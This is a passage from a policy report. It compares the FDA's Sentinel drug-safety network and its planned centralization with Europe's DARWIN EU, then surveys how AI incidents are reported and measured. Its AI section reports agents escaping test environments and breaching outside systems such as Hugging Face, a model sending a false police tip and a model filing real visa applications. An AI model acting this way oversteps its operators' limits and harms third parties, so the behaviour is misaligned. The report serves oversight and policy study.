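Sentinel's claims data could show how many people took clozapine and how closely they followed the testing schedule. To describe the patients who developed neutropenia, researchers reviewed medical charts through the linked network, using text-search software to speed up the review. In November 2024, the FDA presented the findings and other evidence to its advisers, who voted 14 to 1 that the documentation requirements were not necessary for safe use. The FDA ended the program in June 2025, which should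 make the drug easier to get.

Software still reads doctors' notes better for some conditions than for others. One Innovation Center project at Vanderbilt tested how well a program could find suicide attempts and unusual behavior during sleep. The program scored 0.77 for suicide attempts but only 0.31 for sleep behavior, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of real cases the program found with the share of flagged records that were correct.

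The new network has also so far had little effect on who must do a study. In the first assessment, the Operations Center explained that a sufficiency determination considers only ARIA's own database and programs, not separate health record networks or chart reviews. In 2025 it said the work of bringing clinical data into ARIA was still under way. Until the FDA finishes that work, it could hold the records needed to answer a question and still find ARIA insufficient.

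## Whether to centralize the data: Sentinel 3.0 and Europe's DARWIN EU

The FDA plans to replace Sentinel's distributed network. In November 2025, it told the drug industry's negotiators that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would hold all the data on one central platform. Europe's regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), by contrast, began building a network in 2022 called DARWIN EU, which leaves the records with their holders and uses the data model that OMOP developed.

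### What the FDA told the companies

The FDA described its plan during the talks it holds with drug companies every five years over the fees they pay it. At the first meeting on drug safety, on November 5, the FDA said that staff across the agency would be able to use the central data. Two weeks later, it added that its scientists, whose questions now go through the Operations Center, would run analyses directly and need less outside help with methods.

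On November 5, the FDA said it wanted to keep meeting its legal obligations, run the program more efficiently and respond flexibly to new safety problems and public health emergencies, all goals that a distributed network could also pursue. It gave a more specific reason in January 2026, when it told patient and consumer groups that a "centralized ecosystem" would serve its centers for drugs, biologics and medical devices. The biologics center, which regulates vaccines, has its own surveillance program within the Sentinel Initiative. According to the FDA, that program has shortened data delays and established links to 37 state and local vaccination registries. The drug center could presumably use these links too if both centers worked from one platform.

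When the companies asked about data quality, the FDA said the new platform would include laboratory results and the text of medical records, and would apply standard checks. Better clinical data would help, since the lack of it is the most common reason for finding ARIA insufficient. But Sentinel already runs standard checks on every partner's data, and its distributed network of linked claims and health records already has some of this clinical detail. In December the FDA said this network had shown that many of the causes of insufficiency could be solved, and that its lessons would be valuable even if the FDA changed the architecture.

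The FDA wanted to do more of the work itself, so it asked to spend part of Sentinel's existing fee money on ten full-time staff to replace contractors. It did not ask for money to expand the system. Sentinel has completed 784 analyses since 2016, or about 80 a year, so ten people doing all of them would each have to finish about eight a year. That's manageable if most are simple counts, but a study like the one of dabigatran can take a team years.

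The companies mostly asked about access and money. They asked whether they could use the data in Sentinel 3.0, and the FDA answered that this would depend on its agreements with data suppliers, much as it does now. On December 10 they asked for wider access to data and analyses, more openness about sufficiency determinations, and quarterly meetings. They also asked how much of Sentinel's budget came from their fees, and said those fees should supplement government money, not replace it. A week later, the FDA replied that parts of this proposal were not feasible. The meeting minutes record no objection from the companies to centralization.

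### Three contracts and a bridge

The plan is behind schedule. In a notice to contractors, the FDA (2024) said it was launching Sentinel 3.0 in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. It planned one contract for a "Data Hub", which would supply both health data and scientific support, and another for managing the program. The FDA's *Proposed New Contracting Approach for Sentinel System 3*, an undated request for comments, proposed a different arrangement in which several companies would compete for work in at least ten categories.

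At the end of May 2025, the FDA asked contractors for information again, in *RFI SENTINEL 3.0* (2025), and gave them 14 days to reply. It posted a synopsis of the planned contract on September 25, then changed its plans once more. The FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), issued on March 2, describes three contracts:

- A *data broker* would buy or license health records from many sources, remove the identifying details and give the FDA access. One company would have full legal responsibility for all the data.
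- A second contractor would operate the central platform, which the government would own. The FDA says this platform already exists and that it does not want anyone to build or host another.
- A third would provide scientific support, including complex studies of drug safety.

Three days later, the agency published a draft of the broker's contract, *Draft Request for Proposal_Sentinel 3.0_Tiers 1-6* (2026). Both documents state that they will not lead to an award, so in March 2026 the FDA was still finding out whether any company could do the broker's job.

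The March notice leaves some doubt about whether all the data will be stored centrally, as the FDA said in November it would be. Contractors are to assume that data is "delivered to, accessed through, or integrated with" the government's platform. Delivery means copying the records to the FDA. Access through the platform could mean that some records stay on a supplier's computers and FDA staff query them remotely.

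In January 2026, the FDA announced that it would give Harvard Pilgrim a contract without competition to keep Sentinel 2.0 running until it could award Sentinel 3.0. According to *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026), the work covers ARIA, the linked claims and health records, and program management. HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026) gives the contract's maximum value as $31,654,145. The contract began on March 29, 2026, with a six-month term and $10.5 million committed. Two six-month options could extend it to September 28, 2027.

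The first term ended on September 28, 2026. To keep the network under contract after that date, the FDA would have needed to exercise the first option or have a successor ready, and there is little sign of a successor. In early November, the contract-tracking site CLEATUS still listed *Sentinel System Data Platform BPA* as a forecast with no documents attached. This is weak evidence, because the listing repeats the older idea of a Data Hub and may be out of date.

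| Part of the plan | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Bridge contract for the present network | In force since March 29, 2026 |
| Data broker | Draft request for proposals, March 2026 |
| Central platform | Exists, according to the FDA; operating contract planned |
| Scientific support | Outlined in the March notices |
| Ten FDA analysts | Requested in December 2025; agreement in principle on resources in January 2026 |
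| User fees for 2028–2032 | Proposed agreement published in August 2026; Congress has to pass a law |

### The proposed user-fee agreement

The FDA and the companies reached an agreement in principle on Sentinel's resources on January 28, 2026, and finished all their negotiations by May. The proposed agreement, published in August, covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the FDA would support Sentinel 3.0's "operating model" by continuing to invest in data infrastructure, processes, tools and training for its reviewers.

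The companies had asked for four technical meetings a year on Sentinel 3.0 and would get two. The FDA also told patient and consumer groups in April that it would explore ways for a company to propose its approach to a post-approval study before the drug is approved. The companies had wanted to do this through short "concept briefs", so that the FDA could reject an unsuitable design before anyone wrote a full protocol. The April outline includes a promise of simpler annual reporting but does not mention wider access to Sentinel's data.

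The agreement seems to commit the FDA to very little on Sentinel's timing. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) lists dozens of the letter's deliverables with their dates, and none concerns Sentinel. Public comments closed on October 16, 2026, and the FDA has until January 15, 2027 to send its recommendations to Congress. The current fee program expires on September 30, 2027, two days after the latest day the bridge contract can end. If both Congress and the procurement run late, the FDA could lose the old network and the fees for the new one in the same week.

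### From OMOP to DARWIN EU

OMOP's investigators set up its successor, OHDSI (pronounced "Odyssey"), as a collaboration open to anyone willing to contribute time, data or money. The first annual meeting, at Columbia University in October 2014, drew 58 people. A survey before the meeting found 58 databases already using OMOP's data model. Together they held 682 million patient records, though many patients appeared more than once.

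OHDSI does not have a central store of records. A researcher posts a proposed study, other members comment on it, and volunteers at several sites test the code. Any member with suitable data can then run the program and send back summary results. OMOP had found that the same study could give opposite answers in different databases, so OHDSI's founders warned against simply merging the results. If results differ too much between sites, the researchers report them separately.

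Many European hospitals and research institutes converted their records with grants from the European Health Data and Evidence Network, a project that the European Union and drug companies funded. Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam led the project's academic side, and in February 2022 the EMA chose the center to set up and coordinate DARWIN EU (the Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network).

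By early 2025, DARWIN EU had about 30 data partners in 16 countries, with records on roughly 180 million people, and had carried out dozens of studies. Its partners are more varied than Sentinel's and include several hospitals, a cancer registry, an Estonian biobank, and collections of family doctors' records in the Netherlands, Catalonia and Britain. Europe's many separate health systems have no equivalent of the large American insurers that receive bills from every provider a member visits.

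### How a DARWIN EU study runs

A study usually starts with a question from one of the EMA's scientific committees or a national regulator. For example, the EMA's drug safety committee might ask how many women of childbearing age take valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a fetus. One of the network's first studies was on this question.

The coordination center at Erasmus first checks which databases can answer the question. A hospital's records may show valproate given on the ward but miss most prescriptions from family doctors. The center then writes a protocol, the EMA reviews it, and both post it in a public catalog of studies. Each chosen partner also has to get any approval its country or institution requires, which may mean a quick internal review or a wait for a committee that meets once a month.

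The center then sends out a program written in R, a free statistical language. For common questions, such as how many people have a disease or take a drug, it uses ready-made software and changes only the settings. The partners run the program, check the results and return tables. Counts below five are normally hidden to protect patients. The center then sends the EMA a report, which the agency publishes.

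This is much the same cycle as Sentinel's, but Sentinel doesn't need approval from ethics boards, and its partners rarely hide small counts from the Operations Center. Hiding small counts matters little in a study of valproate use, which involves thousands of women, but it could ruin a study of a rare harm. If ten databases each had three cases, each would report only "fewer than five", and researchers would know only that the total was between 10 and 40, rather than 30 (assuming each database showed that it had at least one case).

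Most of DARWIN EU's studies so far have described diseases or the use of medicines. It has done far fewer studies comparing the rate of a harm between two drugs, an area where Sentinel has the longer record. Its experience therefore shows that a regulator can get routine answers from a distributed network across many countries, but provides less evidence about how well such a network would settle a dispute like the one over dabigatran.

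### Speed

A distributed study can't finish until its slowest partner returns its results. If each of 13 partners independently has a 90% chance of doing so within a week, the chance that all 13 do is 0.9¹³, or about 25%. With 30 partners, it falls to 4%. The delay recurs every time someone changes the analysis. If the records are on one platform, an analyst can notice an odd result in the morning, adjust for another illness and have a new answer by the afternoon.

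Of the two adjusted studies of dabigatran, the one using Medicare, a single database, produced results more than three years before the one using data from Sentinel's eight partners. The gap may be only partly due to Sentinel's data being spread across partners, because much of the wait was probably due to designing and reviewing the Sentinel study, whose protocol was ready only a few months before the Medicare results appeared. Centralization would not shorten those steps.

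Centralizing the data would also not make the bills arrive sooner, because records have to reach the insurer before the insurer can send them on, and a broker adds another step. The FDA would gain most on questions that need many rounds of analysis, and less on simple counts in data that are already a year old.

### Clinical detail and longer histories

A central platform could correct one of Sentinel's worst weaknesses, which is that nobody can follow a patient from one insurer to the next. Each record holder could turn a patient's name and date of birth into the same scrambled code before removing them. The broker could then match the codes and join the patient's records without learning who the patient was. Researchers could then see a cancer that appeared five years after treatment, even if the patient had changed jobs and insurers in between. The March notice doesn't promise this, and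 matching codes doesn't require a central store, but it's much easier when one organization handles all the data.

Doctors' notes are harder to centralize because they may contain a patient's name, a relative's name or the town where an accident happened, and software that removes such details will miss some. In a distributed network, the program can read the notes at the hospital and send out only the relevant fact, such as whether the patient smokes. The FDA wants the text of health records on its platform, so it will have to either accept some risk of exposing patients or receive only extracts made by someone else.

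Removing names also makes it harder to check diagnoses against patients' charts, a step the rotavirus study took. The FDA's undated request for comments asked suppliers of insurance claims for access to medical charts when needed. The agency's ability to check diagnoses will depend heavily on whether every supplier provides that access.

The FDA could also lose the partners' knowledge of their own records, since a broker that licenses data from an intermediary may have nobody to ask about unusual entries. Putting the databases on one platform would not remove the differences between them that caused problems for OMOP.

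### Cost

No published figures show which design is cheaper. At full value, the bridge contract costs about $21 million a year. A procurement forecast in HigherGov's *Sentinel System 3.0 Data Hub* put the hub at between $13 million and $20 million, but it predates the plan for three contracts and does not make clear how many years the money would cover. When the companies asked what Sentinel had cost each year since 2018, the FDA said the forthcoming request for proposals would be a better guide to future costs.

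In a distributed network, every study takes staff time at each partner, so the hundredth analysis costs nearly as much as the tenth. With licensed data, the FDA pays a large sum at the start, and each further analysis costs little more than the time of the agency's own staff. Centralization therefore makes more sense for an agency that runs many analyses. However, the FDA would have to renew its licenses, and a single broker that supplied all its data would be in a strong position to raise the price.

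DARWIN EU's partners use the OMOP model for their own research and for OHDSI studies, so the EMA does not have to pay the whole cost of converting and maintaining their data. Sentinel's model has fewer users outside the FDA's work.

### Privacy and the holders' consent

A theft from a central platform could expose everyone in it, while a theft from one Sentinel partner would expose only that partner's members. Removing names reduces the danger but does not eliminate it. But one well-defended platform may be safer than 13 organizations whose defenses vary in quality. The partners would keep their own copies of the records either way.

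The bigger change is that, instead of deciding query by query how its data may be used, as a Sentinel partner does, a company that licenses its records to a broker decides only once, when it signs the contract. FDA staff could then ask any question the license allowed, including how well drugs work or which hospitals have the most complications. Sentinel's founders avoided those uses so as not to alarm the partners.

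Some partners may therefore refuse. Five of the 13 belong to Kaiser Permanente, whose representative said it would not have joined a central database. Kaiser's records are unusually valuable because it both insures and treats its members. OMOP's survey of record holders suggests that the FDA would still find enough patients to meet its legal target, but it could lose some of its best data.

In Europe, the EMA had much less choice. Health records there fall under European data protection law and various national rules, and many of the holders are public bodies that could not sell a copy.

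### The regulator's own skills

Much of the practical knowledge of how to run a Sentinel study is at Harvard Pilgrim, not the FDA. The agency evidently depends on this one contractor, since it cited Harvard Pilgrim's expertise to justify the bridge contract. Bringing the analysis in-house would reduce that dependence and let FDA scientists explore the data themselves and learn its faults.

However, the FDA has to find people to do this work. The proposed fee agreement includes money to return drug review staffing to its fiscal 2025 level, so the agency would take on new analytical work while still refilling old jobs. At the April meeting, patient and consumer groups doubted that it could attract and keep enough qualified staff. If it can't, the contract for scientific support will grow, and the FDA will have replaced one outside team with another that knows the data less well.

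The EMA also depends on an outside team, at Erasmus, for DARWIN EU, but it has two other ways to get studies done. Its own analysts use several licensed databases of medical records, most of which come from family doctors. It also hires research groups for studies that neither DARWIN EU nor its own analysts can handle.

### Who can check the results

Most of the published criticism of the FDA's plans has come from the patient and consumer groups at the 2026 meetings, and it is more about openness than architecture. In January, participants were disappointed at how few of Sentinel's results had led to action and questioned whether it was worth its cost. They wanted public access to the data so that others could verify the findings. The FDA replied that its agreements with the partners allow only the agency to access the data, but that researchers can apply separately for much of the Medicare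 and Medicaid data.

In April, several participants objected that independent researchers would be excluded from the twice-yearly meetings between the FDA and the companies. They also said that Sentinel's existing public meetings gave them no real chance to raise questions about psychiatric drugs or drugs taken during pregnancy.

Centralization could make this better or worse. A government-owned platform could let approved researchers repeat the FDA's analyses without removing any records, but only if the licenses permit it. A commercial supplier that sells the same data to drug companies has an obvious reason to refuse permission. The FDA could at least keep publishing its code, whichever design it chose.

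The FDA could use both designs, keeping licensed insurance claims on its own platform for quick and repeated analyses while continuing to send queries to holders such as Kaiser that will not hand over their records. The EMA already works in roughly this way, as OMOP did. The March notice seems to allow it, since it provides for data that the FDA only accesses through its platform.

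## What AI developers report about incidents today

The FDA and the EMA can get counts from health records they do not hold, but no regulator has an equivalent way to query AI developers' logs. When an AI system causes harm or nearly does, the public usually finds out because somebody chose to disclose it, so most of the evidence about AI incidents resembles spontaneous reports. A few measured rates exist, but each developer calculates its own from data that outsiders cannot see.

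### How incidents came to light in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in the summer of 2026 when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that acts on its own, for example by running programs or filling in web forms.) OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said in July that its models had gained access to three outside organizations' systems. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that in August Meta became the third large developer to disclose a breach of another company's systems during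 safety testing.

It is hard to tell from these disclosures whether such incidents were becoming more common or developers had only started looking for them. As with the reports of bleeding on dabigatran, a denominator would help, such as the number of test runs with internet access, but nobody has published one for AI agents.

AI developers have disclosed some incidents late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

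In other cases, the developer itself didn't know about the incident at first. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two examples. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Another model was supposed to practice on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

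Most of these incidents happened in testing. Harms to ordinary users tend to surface through complaints, news stories and lawsuits. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit can reveal a lot about one case, including the full conversations, but not how many similar cases there are.

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where its developer has no log of what it does. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers' records are unlikely to include incidents involving open models or the total use of those models, so Matias and Zhang argue for reporting that does not depend on developers.

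### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report "serious incidents". It defines a serious incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

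The first duty, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. They must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines for a first report, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

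The second duty, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. But an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for most of these systems. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. The reporting duty depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it presumably starts on those dates too. The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed.

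The same law changed who supervises many products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, and will receive incident reports about them. This seems to include chatbots that run on their maker's own model. One office could then see reports about several competing chatbots, which is a better starting point for comparison than reports spread across national authorities.

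OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This appears to be the first time a regulator has publicly used a report made under these new AI laws. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, since it killed or injured no one and arguably did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

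### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations or have started to. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what they have to report as "critical safety incidents":

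- access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without permission, or a loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as a cyberattack
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

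The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an authority that can act, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

California officials told Pho that the Hugging Face breach did not meet this threshold (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Fischer and Presta think no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

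New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. Both use essentially the same definition as California's SB 53 but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

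| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 to 15 days | Mostly postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to another authority in an emergency | In force |
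| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a shorter deadline would not help with incidents nobody has noticed. If the false tip in Philadelphia had been reportable, Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline even though more than two months had passed since the model sent the tip.

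California's SB 53 (text at Counsel Stack) requires a reporting form with four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's form has the same four. Members of the public can also file reports in both states. Neither form has to include how many people were using the model or how many times it had done the same task without trouble.

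The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries that combine the incidents and leave out names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The state has not yet published one. The state says AI models escaped from test environments dozens of times in the year the first summary will cover, but if Fischer and Presta are right about the threshold, that summary could show few incidents or none.

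In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and say that California still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The state seems to agree, since Governor Gavin Newsom asked in September 2026 for proposals to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released in November, would require companies to report more kinds of incident and would cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. They are not yet law, and legislators return to Sacramento on December 7.

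OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a post in which the company said that developers should have to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would then have to look for incidents as well as report the ones they happen to find, which shorter deadlines alone would not require.

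### Washington's voluntary channels

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, it told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A 2026 White House policy framework would override such state laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* still listed it as a proposal in July. An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, so developers still have to follow them unless Congress or a court intervenes.

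No federal law clearly requires a developer to report an AI breakout. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but none of its four layers of controls is a system for reporting incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3, the companies agreed to announce, by the end of the month, a process for checking that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). These checks should produce records of incidents, but the published milestones include no provision for anyone outside the companies to see them.

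In October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government. Around the same time, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify, though they fall far short of California's threshold.

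The guidance also defines near misses and gives developers a channel for sharing them. It recommends that developers keep tamper-evident logs and reconstruct what an agent did. Developers that keep these logs for every run, including uneventful ones, can also count how often an agent had the opportunity to cause a particular kind of incident.

AI incidents can be hard to investigate without such records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes a May workshop where participants pointed out that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. The participants recommended common formats for documenting incidents.

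Companies also have a reason not to be candid, because an incident report may show what a company knew and when, which would help anyone suing it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, in the same week that the state recommended wider reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and openly. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and rules on which data developers must keep. Legal protection would probably lead to more reports, but governments would have to limit it carefully so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a harm by reporting it first.

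### Sharing between companies and public databases

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help one developer fix a weakness that another has found. The agreement is much less useful to outsiders, because most of the information stays among the members and the agreement covers warnings rather than how often something goes wrong.

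Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors have built since 2020, mostly from news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Because both depend on what journalists cover, they are more likely to include a dramatic harm involving a famous chatbot than a faulty decision by obscure hiring software, which reporters and even the person affected may never learn about.

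Counting incidents is also hard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 of the database's entries and finds that some kinds of incident have no obvious boundaries. If one faulty system harms thousands of people over several years, an editor could record it as one incident or as thousands. Reports are often vague about which AI system was involved or whether AI caused the harm. A rising total in such a database could therefore reflect more harm, more press coverage or a change in how editors record incidents.

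The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. If regulators adopted it, they could more easily combine reports from several countries and spot duplicates. They would still need another source of data on how much AI systems are used.

### OpenAI's weekly rates

OpenAI published some of the best-known measured rates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

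To get these figures, OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to write guides describing the signs to look for and the responses it wanted from its models. It then estimated how often the signs appeared in real conversations, presumably using software to read most of them. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates because such conversations are so rare.

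These figures give the share of users who show signs in a given week, so they have a denominator but are not incidence rates. The share for a whole year would also be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but in a fixed group of weekly users it could reach 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. Nobody can tell from the published figure which is closer to the truth, but OpenAI could find out by following accounts over time.

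The figures also don't show how often ChatGPT causes harm. Many people are suicidal for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some may turn to one for help. In a 2023 US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Researchers would need a cohort or self-controlled study to estimate ChatGPT's effect, and confounding could bias either one.

OpenAI also measured how its models respond. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it scored an updated version of GPT-5 as giving the desired kind of response 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. These scores are useful for comparing the two versions, but they don't measure how often the model fails suicidal users in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

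Even if a second developer published a similar percentage, the two might not be comparable. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania was 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, so a developer with identical data that counted messages would look seven times safer than one that counted users. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", meaning that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship. That figure uses a third unit, conversations, and most of the conversations it counts have nothing to do with a crisis.

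Even if two companies used the same definition and counted weekly users, their software might make different mistakes. Suppose 0.07% of each company's users really show signs of psychosis or mania:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of users | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Real cases the software finds | 80% | 80% |
| Other users it flags by mistake | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Published share | 0.066% | 0.156% |

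Company B appears to have more than twice as many users in crisis, although the true shares are the same. Nearly two-thirds of the people its software flags are not in crisis, compared with about 15% at Company A. To correct for this, an outsider would need each program's error rates, measured on the same set of clinician-checked conversations. OpenAI did not publish its software or the underlying conversations, though it would have had good privacy reasons to withhold the conversations.

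The companies' users may also differ. A chatbot popular with teenagers could have a higher rate than one programmers use at work, regardless of which is safer. An outsider would want the figures split at least by age and country.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. Operators do not have to report how many users they have, so a large count could reflect a large user base. It could also mean that the chatbot offers referrals readily.

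## How AI developers could answer shared safety questions without handing over their logs

A regulator could get comparable rates from several AI developers by sending each the same program and collecting only the totals, as the FDA does with insurers. Drug safety is already a popular model in AI policy, but most proposals copy its system of reporting individual cases rather than its distributed network.

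### Proposals that borrow from drug safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the FDA's approach to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a system for developers and users to report harms after a model's release, and mentions VAERS as an existing example. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford make a similar case based on health care and transportation. Such systems would bring in more spontaneous reports, but would still lack the denominators needed to calculate rates of harm.

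*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) comes closer to Sentinel. It proposes that governments link incident data to usage data, and cites the FDA's drug monitoring as a precedent. Governments could start by asking companies for the number of users, the volume of use by industry and region, and how often AI applications have tools such as a web browser. Companies might supply the figures voluntarily, as payment firms do for Britain's Office for National Statistics, or a law could require them to. The figures would give regulators denominators for incident rates, but somebody would still have to count incidents the same way at every company.

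Hospitals have gone further with distributed monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a test in a simulated clinical setting at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. Each site processed its own data, and a shared platform tracked the inputs to radiology AI tools, their outputs and how often human readers agreed with them. In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI plans a registry through which health systems will share agreed measures of how their AI tools perform, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. These hospitals hold data on AI tools that other companies make, much as Sentinel's insurers hold data on other companies' drugs. For a chatbot or a coding agent, however, the developer usually holds the most complete record.

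Researchers outside the companies have to estimate use from public data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, could do this well for self-driving cars, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions and the state has figures for the miles driven. For deepfakes, they had to fall back on how many people had starred eight popular programs on the code-sharing site GitHub.

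*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans sought support. The estimated failures rose from 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But total conversations on the subject tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

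These totals depend on bold assumptions. The team applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot, and assumed that all chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT did on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. So the estimated number of failures is probably much too high. The team's model gave a probability of only 59% that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. If each developer counted such conversations with the same program, researchers would need far fewer assumptions.

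### Sentinel's parts, applied to AI developers

The following design is a hypothetical adaptation of Sentinel, not a summary of any published proposal.

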